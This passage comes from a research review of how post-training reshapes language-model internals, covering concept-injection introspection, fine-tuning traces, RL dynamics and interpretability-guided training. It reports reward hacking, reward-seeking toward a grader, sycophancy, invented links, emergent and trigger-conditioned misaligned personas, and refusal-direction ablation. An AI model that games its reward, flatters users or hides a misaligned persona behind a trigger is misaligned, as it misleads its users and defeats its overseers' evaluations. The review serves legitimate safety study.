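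If the base model has both kinds of feature, post-training may have created the connection between them. The connection may also have existed already in the base model without a visible effect. An injection can only suppress a gate that is already active, and a base model that says yes on 42% of trials without an injection may not activate its "no" features much when it answers. One could test this by giving the base model a text in which "no" is clearly the next word and checking whether an injected concept suppresses the gate.

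Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, give another reason not to judge from the answers alone. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied any injection. They read out the answer that each layer's activations favoured and found a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. A base model that fails one version of the test could have a similar signal that its answers don't show.

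Refusal training can also hide a circuit. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma's instruct model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Post-training seems to have made the ability usable but also suppressed much of it.

The best-supported conclusion is that post-training created a working route from the injection to the answer. It is still unclear whether post-training built the parts of that route.

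### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. Both models reported detecting an injection in many of the trials that had one and in none of the control trials, but they often named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

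Correct guesses also came later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. The model probably names the right concept because the injection keeps pushing its output towards that word. This fits the Gemma results, where detection and naming relied on largely separate mechanisms.

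A more damaging possibility is that the injection simply makes the model answer yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this problem in small models, using control questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias toward yes in their larger models, but more when the control question resembled the original prompt. At one layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections on average, but strong injections there also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

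At many layers, the injected models were also about as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. At the other layers, they reported injections in themselves more often, which Lederman and Mahowald first took as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They became less confident in this when long prompts about the model itself produced about as few reports as the prompts about another model, which suggested that prompt length explained much of the gap.

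The Gemma study partly answers the yes-bias objection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs. If detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the model along a single "yes" direction, opposite injections could not both succeed. This result rules out the simplest kind of bias, but not a more complicated one that applies to any question in this format.

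Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual rather than monitoring their internal states specifically.

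This matters a great deal for whether "introspection" is the right word, but less for when the circuit formed. A general anomaly detector would still be new structure if the base model lacked one, though it is more plausible that such a detector was inherited from the base model. Predicting text often requires a model to detect when something is out of place, for instance before a character says "wait, what?", and some of Gemma's evidence carriers respond to interjections and abrupt transitions.

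### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a narrow topic can also leave new traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same kinds of model organisms.

The researchers ran each model, before and after this training, on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the training topic. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

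$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{tuned}}_{ij} - h^{\text{before}}_{ij}\bigr)$$

They then translated this vector into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever a token represents. For the model that had learned to prefer cats, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the tuned model with the vector produced text that resembled its training data.

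An AI agent given these results and up to five test prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, did so for 39%. The traces also remained readable when the researchers compared a tuned chat model with its original base model, where the difference included all of the chat training.

The vector is an average over unrelated texts, so it captures a shift that is present whatever the model reads. This shift is more like a constant bias than a circuit, which computes something from its input. The researchers suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing baking a little.

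They tested this by replacing the tuned model's activation along this one direction with the activation from before the training:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the trace, and I − P keeps the rest. In three models fine-tuned on false facts, replacing the part along the trace made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as one would expect if the bias were overfitting. In Gemma, predictions on ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing other directions also disrupted that model.

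The bias probably points towards features the models already had, since the vectors translate into ordinary words such as "cat" and "culinary", which the models could already represent. Kassem and colleagues' steering results are consistent with this, because directions they found in similar model organisms often worked in the model from before the training.

But the models learned more than the bias. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. Two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well, while Llama learned them less well. The facts must therefore depend at least partly on changes that this method does not reveal, which could include new associations.

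Chat training left few or no readable traces, so model organisms can make the effects of post-training look easier to find than they usually are. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when creating model organisms. Chat training could still have built a circuit, because averaging over unrelated text would miss one that acts only in certain situations, as Gemma's gates do.

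Even a constant bias can have effects that depend on the input. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve detection in Gemma's instruct model and applied it in every trial. On 100 concepts it had not been trained on, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives. The same layers remained important, so the vector seems to have amplified the existing circuit. The model became worse at recognising text that someone else had inserted into its responses, so the vector did not improve self-knowledge in general.

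Training such a vector on the *base* model would be a good test of what post-training built. If one constant shift let the base model tell the trials apart, most of the circuit would have to be there already. A failure would be weaker evidence that post-training built the circuit, since the base model might have it but need more than one vector to use it.

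## Why would post-training mostly reuse what pretraining built?

In most of the cases so far, post-training changed how strongly a model used its existing structure, or what triggered that structure. One possible reason is that the training objective often penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour.

### What a reward does to a rare behaviour

Many post-training methods try to raise a reward r(y) while keeping the new model π close to a frozen reference model π_ref. For a single prompt, the objective is:

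$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. To find the best π, define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives:

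$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. The best new model multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, an operation known as an exponential tilt. (DPO uses the same formula in reverse, treating the change in log-probability as a reward.)

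Suppose responses that show a behaviour earn 1 more point of reward than those that don't. With β = 0.2, the odds of the behaviour rise by a factor of exp(1/0.2), or about 148. A behaviour that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A behaviour that starts at one in a million gets the same boost but reaches only about 0.015%, which is too rare for a user to notice.

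Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the tilt as sharpening the starting model. They think if a concept is too rare after SFT, later training can hardly teach it without degrading the model's other abilities. Before teaching Llama 3.1 8B new traits through DPO, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show each trait, because the model did not display some of them by default.

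### What the formula leaves out

The one-in-a-million behaviour stays rare only because of the chosen β. The table shows how common it becomes with the same reward and weaker penalties.

| Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

Repeated training has a similar effect. If developers run a second round with β = 0.2 and use the result of the first as the new reference, the one-in-a-million behaviour reaches 2.2%, and after a third round it reaches 77%. Many reasoning runs use no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the reason they reuse old structure. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were.

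The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may never do. And it treats each prompt separately, although all prompts share the same weights. A behaviour that is rare on hard problems may be common on easy ones, and training on the easy ones can make it more common on the hard ones too.

More importantly, the formula describes only the model's outputs, not its internal structure. If training raises a model's accuracy at multiplication from 1% to 60%, the formula fits equally well whether the model memorised answers or learned to multiply.

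### Learning from one's own outputs

A better explanation for reuse is that RL learns only from responses the model already produces. Olmo 3's RL samples eight responses per prompt, so a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses appears at least once for about 8% of prompts. One pass over its roughly 105,000 prompts produces about 840,000 responses, so a behaviour that occurs in one in a million responses would appear less than once on average.

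Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows what follows from this in a very simple setting. The model chooses among a few actions, each with a score θ_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under RL, the average update to a score is proportional to:

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here π_i is the action's current probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the model's average reward. Suppose two actions start at 10% and 5% and both earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns zero. Both have an advantage of 0.85, but the first gets twice the update because the model samples it twice as often, so its lead keeps growing. The exponential tilt would raise both probabilities by the same factor and keep their ratio at two to one. The path of training therefore favours common behaviour even more than the exponential tilt does.

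Imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) strengthens rare actions much more than RL does. If an action has probability p and reward 1, and all others have reward 0, RL raises its score in proportion to p(1 − p), while SFT on an example of that action raises it in proportion to 1 − p. The SFT update is therefore 1/p times as large, or twice as large at p = 0.5 and a million times as large at p = 0.000001. This is probably part of why distillation, which is SFT on another model's outputs, seems to change reasoning models more than RL does.

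A behaviour that starts out rare can still become common during training. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8 and a hack earns 1. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to attempt the task honestly. With enough further training, it switches to the hack because the hack earns more.

The toy model bears more directly on internals. If two internal processes lead to equally good responses, they receive the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start gets most of the reinforcement. An old circuit that already produces some right answers would therefore have a head start over a new circuit that produces the same answers. Geodesic cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar dynamics in language models, but they had deliberately trained the starting models to mix several patterns.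 How often this happens in ordinary post-training is unknown.

### Small changes to the weights

Another possible explanation is that post-training barely changes the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% under SFT. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

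They then repeated two of the runs from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched the old ones in over 90% of weights and scored slightly higher on average, so the other weights seem to have contributed little.

The percentages depend on how small a change has to be for a weight to count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any difference up to 0.00001. But these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which smaller numbers are spaced more closely. Near 0.001, the spacing is about 0.0000076, so a weight could move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that scales with the weight. By that measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

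Rounding hides many of the remaining changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but the learning rate is so low that about 99% keep the same value after rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical update size of 0.000003. The optimiser usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

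Different RL runs change many of the same weights, which rounding alone doesn't explain. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was about 0.58 (where 1 means identical sets), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs, the extra overlap disappeared. Which weights RL changes therefore depends partly on how earlier training arranged them.

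They also found that RL mostly preserves the strongest directions of the weight matrices, while SFT rotates them more. That fits with reuse, though strong directions are not always the important ones. For example, when Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B's activations, the model kept its accuracy on science questions.

Still, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on what the network computes. A neuron adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Suppose it has 5,120 inputs of size 1 with random signs, and weights of typical size 0.02. Its sum is usually about 0.02 × √5,120, or 1.4. If training moves every weight by just 0.0001 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.51. Changing each weight by 0.5% of the typical size therefore shifts the sum by more than a third of its usual size, enough to turn many neurons on or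 off. If only a fifth of the weights move, the sum still shifts by about 7%, and later layers can amplify the difference.

Although RL's updates are sparse, they would also have plenty of room for a new circuit. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they can affect almost any direction of a layer's input. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL changed 14% of the 671 billion weights, or about 94 billion.

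The sparsity does support the explanation based on the model's own outputs. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on a model's own correct solutions, 91% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Adding a KL penalty to an RL run barely changed the share of unchanged weights (69.8% with the penalty, 68.8% without). These comparisons used several public models with different training settings, so learning rates may account for part of the contrast. But the source of the examples seems to matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

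### How much there is to learn from

Pretraining also provides far more information to learn from. Olmo 3 predicted 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, each with one right answer from a large vocabulary. SFT used less than 1% as many tokens. In RL, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, regardless of the response's length, so one pass over Olmo's prompts yields at most 840,000 bits of reward, or 105 kilobytes. The 200,000 labels in its DPO data total 25 kilobytes at one bit each, although the texts carry more information because other models wrote them.

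This makes it very unlikely that RL teaches a model much about history or chemistry through rewards alone. It is a weaker argument against new circuits, because a circuit can be compact. Researchers studied induction heads in a minimal transformer where only three numbers made up the head. A few hundred thousand bits would be enough to select a much more complicated circuit, if the model produced the right partial successes during training.

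Some methods provide a richer signal without supplying new outputs. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert counts among the core post-training methods, the model writes its own responses and a stronger model supplies a target at every token. The model being trained gets far more information per response than under ordinary RL, but still trains mostly on text it would write anyway. Comparing the circuits that form under on-policy distillation and ordinary RL would help show whether the amount of signal or the source of the text matters more.

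### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Most arguments for reuse assume that a rare behaviour gets little reinforcement, which is less true of a behaviour that helps on many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts accordingly.

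A simple calculation shows why variety might have this effect. If a run makes 1,000 updates on a single task, a trick that works only on that task and a strategy that works everywhere are both practiced for 1,000 updates. If the developers spread those updates evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick gets 10. The general strategy can still get close to 1,000, provided that what the model learns about it on one task carries over to the others.

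An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, takes this further. It gives every task a local skill and a reward-seeking skill, both of which improve with practice and partly transfer to similar tasks. Reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting probability if there were enough different tasks, and it needed more tasks the rarer it was at the start. These results assume that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. In simpler versions of the model, it could also win without an initial advantage if the skill improved fast enough. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that improving a task's local skill doesn't make a reward-seeker better at that task.

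If the prediction holds for large models, new general structure should be most likely to form during RL on varied tasks. Many tasks would consistently reinforce a mechanism for checking work or inferring how a grader will judge an answer, while changes that help on only one task would get little reinforcement. Studies of RL on mathematics alone could then underestimate how much new structure forms in models trained on a broad mixture. But the theory is about which strategies become common, and a strategy can become common without new structure if more situations trigger an existing circuit.

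The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that their grader and another authority favored different actions, and later checkpoints more often chose the action the grader favored. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL run was probably much smaller than o3's, so this result is only weak evidence against the theory, but it suggests that ordinary RL doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

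### Where does pretraining end?

Longer RL runs weaken the case for reuse somewhat. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two came from a project that trained for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles, and 36% to 38% of their weights were unchanged. For the other three, the figure was 46% to 54%. The training data differed too, so training length may not be the only cause. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of changed weights grows as RL continues. In one run studied by Mukherjee and colleagues, that share grew early and then began to level off at about 20%.

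Midtraining also blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training, because written-out reasoning in the data gives the base model practice at behaviour that RL later rewards. In the exponential tilt, midtraining changes the starting probability. If it raises a way of reasoning from one in a million to 1%, the same RL with β = 0.2 takes it to 60% instead of 0.015%. A researcher who compared only the base and final models would correctly conclude that RL had amplified an old behaviour, but would miss that it was mostly midtraining that had made the behaviour learnable.

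Researchers could use Olmo's public checkpoints to separate the contributions of pretraining and midtraining. They could run the same RL from checkpoints before and after midtraining, then compare the circuits behind the same skill. If RL from the earlier checkpoint strengthened the same circuit more slowly, that circuit probably formed during pretraining. If RL produced a different circuit, or the model never acquired the skill, midtraining probably added something that RL could not easily build by itself.

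## How can interpretability tools guide post-training?

Developers usually find out what post-training has taught a model by testing it afterwards. In its February 2026 essay, Goodfire proposes using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns during training, an approach it calls intentional design. It expects post-training to benefit first because by then "most of the model's representations and internal structure has been formed", so the tools would have many existing features to work with. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

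### Splitting an update into features

Goodfire's main example is a text in which the model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire gives each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature j a score:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{j,t}\,(d_j \cdot g_t)$$

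Here T is the number of tokens, f_{j,t} is the feature's strength at token t, d_j is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at that token. A score far from zero means strengthening or weakening the feature would noticeably change the loss on this text. The scores identified features for maths and pirate speech, but also some with little relevance to either, such as one for transitional phrases that begin with "So".

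Goodfire reports that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient does not stop the model from learning pirate speech along with the maths, because pirate speech still lowers the loss and the model learns to produce it another way. A large network has many ways to do this, but two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose w₁ and w₂ both contribute to pirate speech, both start at zero, and the loss is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². If a researcher blocks every update to w₁, the gradient still pushes w₂ up until it reaches 1, where the loss is zero and the model talks like a pirate.

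In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Tom McGrath of Goodfire also argues that a successful method has to change the loss landscape so that the model naturally learns what its developers want.

Goodfire writes that some algorithms can keep the maths and leave out the pirate speech, but it doesn't describe one for this example. Goodfire eventually wants a language model to look at what each training example would teach and use a written constitution to decide what to keep. Its current methods handle fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

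### Finding out what preference data teaches

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tested a more practical version of this idea on direct preference optimisation (DPO). They wanted to predict, before running DPO, which concepts a preference dataset would teach. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the supervised part of Dolci, Olmo's public post-training data, and trained an SAE on the resulting model. They grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters, then ran the SAE over about 260,000 of Dolci's preference pairs.

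For pair i and a cluster R_m, they measured which response showed more of the cluster's features:

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > 0.01]\bigr)$$

The values c and r are the shares of tokens on which feature g fires in the preferred and rejected responses, respectively. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three of a cluster's four features pass the threshold in the preferred response and one passes in the rejected response, the score is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

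The researchers then sorted the pairs into topics and compared the average score within each topic with the average for all other pairs. This comparison matters because preferred responses may be longer, which would activate more features of every kind. A second version of the method sorts the pairs by prompt to find lessons that apply only to certain requests.

To check the predictions, they ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions based on response topics closely matched the actual changes (R² = 0.9), while those based on prompts, where a group often covers only about 0.1% of the data, matched less closely (R² = 0.58). The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

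The method can also reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Ai2 describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write these stories.

### Four ways to change the lesson

Once developers know that a dataset teaches an unwanted concept, they can try to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four methods:

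| Method | What researchers do during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples or tokens that teach the concept |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction to the prompt that asks for the concept |
| Activation steering | Add the concept's direction to the activations |
| Reward shaping | Subtract a score for the concept from the reward |

They describe all four as "explaining away" the concept. In terms of the exponential tilt, the reward contains a separate term for each concept, and each method removes or cancels the unwanted term.

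The DPO loss shows how this works. With the correction, the loss for one pair becomes:

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta_A\bigr)$$

A preference pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ_θ + λΔ_A). Here Δ_θ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, Δ_A is how much more strongly the preferred response expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training Δ_θ is zero, so this factor is 0.5 for an uncorrected pair. It falls to 0.12 if λΔ_A is 2, because the concept already accounts for the preference, and rises to 0.88 if λΔ_A is −2. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred response expresses the concept less than the rejected one does.

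To test the methods, the researchers planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B's training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote 5% of the SFT responses and wrote new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait in the preferred response and a neutral answer as the rejected one. This was enough to teach the model every trait, and it mentioned goblins in half of its responses to one set of benchmark questions.

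Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping during post-training all reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which no particular word expresses. The test was fairly easy because the researchers knew what they had planted, and each planted pair contrasted the trait with a neutral response.

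### Repairing a real dataset

Dolci itself was a harder test, because some of its preference pairs encourage compliance with harmful requests. DPO on this data made four Llama and Olmo models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement.

Reward shaping was the most consistent remedy. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar rise in unnecessary refusals, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability from DPO. Filtering can only prevent the model from learning an unwanted behavior from the data, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can make the model refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

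Steering on the preferred responses caused a different problem: the refusal direction became less effective in the trained model. Recomputing the direction after training only partly solved this. The researchers suspect that the model learned to counteract the steering because the data pushed the other way. Steering on the rejected responses worked better.

The researchers also tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time: bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables. They counted each kind with a simple text search, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall, but targeting one kind usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold text, for example, seems to detect formatted text in general. SAE features were more selective but had a weaker effect, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several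 features and the researchers used only some of them.

The methods did worst on behaviours tied to particular prompts. DPO made the model more flattering about users' physics theories, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and more likely to invent links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

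The fan fiction result shows why it matters when a behaviour formed. Even after the researchers filtered the relevant examples out of the DPO data, DPO made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The model had probably learned the behaviour during SFT, and related examples in the DPO data amplified it. Likewise, the model was already highly sycophantic after SFT. Reward shaping during DPO brought sycophancy back to roughly that level but no lower, and a very strong correction reduced the model's general ability.

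These results expose a weakness in the theory behind the methods, which treats the reward as a sum of independent concepts. Flattery about physics is not independent, because it is part of a broader habit of flattery. Playfulness is easy to separate from other traits, and it was much easier to control. Raising λ made the model steadily more playful, with a gradual loss of general ability.

### Adding the unwanted trait on purpose

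It may seem strange to prevent a trait by adding it during training. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this method, preventative steering, in their 2025 paper on persona vectors. A persona vector is the average activation when a model shows a trait, such as being evil, minus the average when it doesn't. As *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) explains, researchers add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning:

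$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The researchers add to the model's activations along the "evil" direction during training and stop once training is over. According to Lambert, this works because the model no longer needs to shift in this direction to fit the data. Suppose the training data is easiest to fit when activations reach 5 along this direction, and the model's normally reach 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to add the missing 4. If the researchers add 4 themselves, the weights don't need to change in this direction, and the deployed model's activations return to 1.

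The same arithmetic shows why steering away from the trait can backfire. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights have to add 8 to reach the same point, and the deployed model ends up at 9. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a persona direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, but they ran each condition only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

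The strength of the vector matters too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used preventative steering as a baseline, adding the vector at every token in one layer. A coefficient of 5 worked better than 1.

Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea but supplies the trait through a prompt, which can leave the trait in the model with a new trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt Hitler's persona, adding a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten runs, the persona no longer appeared without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, it appeared nearly 100% of the time on one test, compared with 31% in models trained without inoculation. The training had mainly changed what triggered the persona, so a developer who tested only the default prompt would have missed that it was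 still present.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept instead. For a direction v of length 1, each activation during training becomes:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model then can't use this direction to fit the data. This resembles the projection that failed in the pirate example, but CAFT is meant for data that a model can fit in more than one way. For example, a model can learn to write insecure code with or without becoming malicious in general. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the CAFT paper, discusses the difference in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). If a model can fit the data only by getting around the intervention, training will probably find a way to do that. If the model can also fit the data in another way, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way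 less likely. Nanda summarizes the CAFT results by saying that this "seems to somewhat work".

There is no such alternative for pirate speech, because every training text contains it. Nadaf's Qwen model may be an intermediate case. Without the persona signal, it learned neither the broad misalignment nor the narrow behaviour, so it may have needed that signal for both.

### Rewarding a model through a probe

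Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's internal signals as a reward for reducing hallucinations. Checking the claims in a long answer normally requires a strong model with web search, which is expensive to run throughout reinforcement learning (RL). The Goodfire researchers instead trained probes on Gemma 3 12B's activations to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Their method works like this:

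1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model reviews each suspicious claim and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and further probes on the copy's activations estimate whether a retraction or correction resolved the problem.
4. RL rewards the model for a high probe score, provided that its response is also readable and relevant.

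The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from the model being more careful in the rest of its answer after corrections were inserted, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model, with the probes and inserted corrections but no RL, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The change to the model's weights therefore accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

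The model reduced its errors while making almost as many factual claims, averaging 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6 before training. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although the score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than the judge they replaced, Gemini with search. Rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

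Gemma's activations contained information that the model could not use well when asked directly. Before the RL run, the researchers had Gemma write 256 corrections for each error, then picked the best one either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade them. The probes' choices resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The information needed to identify good corrections was therefore present before the RL run, though it could have formed in pretraining or in Google's post-training.

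The probes read a frozen copy of the model because the model in training could otherwise earn a high reward by changing how it represents false claims. The copy's weights never change, so the model can affect the reward only by writing different text. It could still find text that misleads the copy, but in this experiment writing better corrections was apparently easier.

After training, the reward probes chose corrections just as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. This is encouraging but comes from a single training run. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the trained model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the researchers checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand.

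### Predicting what fine-tuning will change

Bhalla and colleagues made predictions from preference data. Two other 2026 papers predict which parts of a model SFT will change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked maths solutions in its prompt and recorded which SAE features changed most. They then fine-tuned the model on the same kind of solutions. Of the 100 features that changed most in fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in the prompting test. The expected overlap by chance is less than one, since the SAE had 28,672 features. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's maths score, while removing random features did not, so the model's performance depended on them. This fits the view that fine-tuning often strengthens structure that a prompt can already trigger.

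The researchers also used these features to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect. In the main experiments, the predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in test scores. But the researchers chose to test the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate a correlation. The method predicts the size of a change but not its direction, and almost every subject got worse. It also did poorly for RL, where the features that changed in the prompting test overlapped much less with those that changed in training.

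The prompting test depends on structure the model already has. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when the task is new to the model. Some developers locate the weights that matter most for a task and train only those. If the model can't yet do the task, this search may pick weights that have little to do with how the model will eventually do it.

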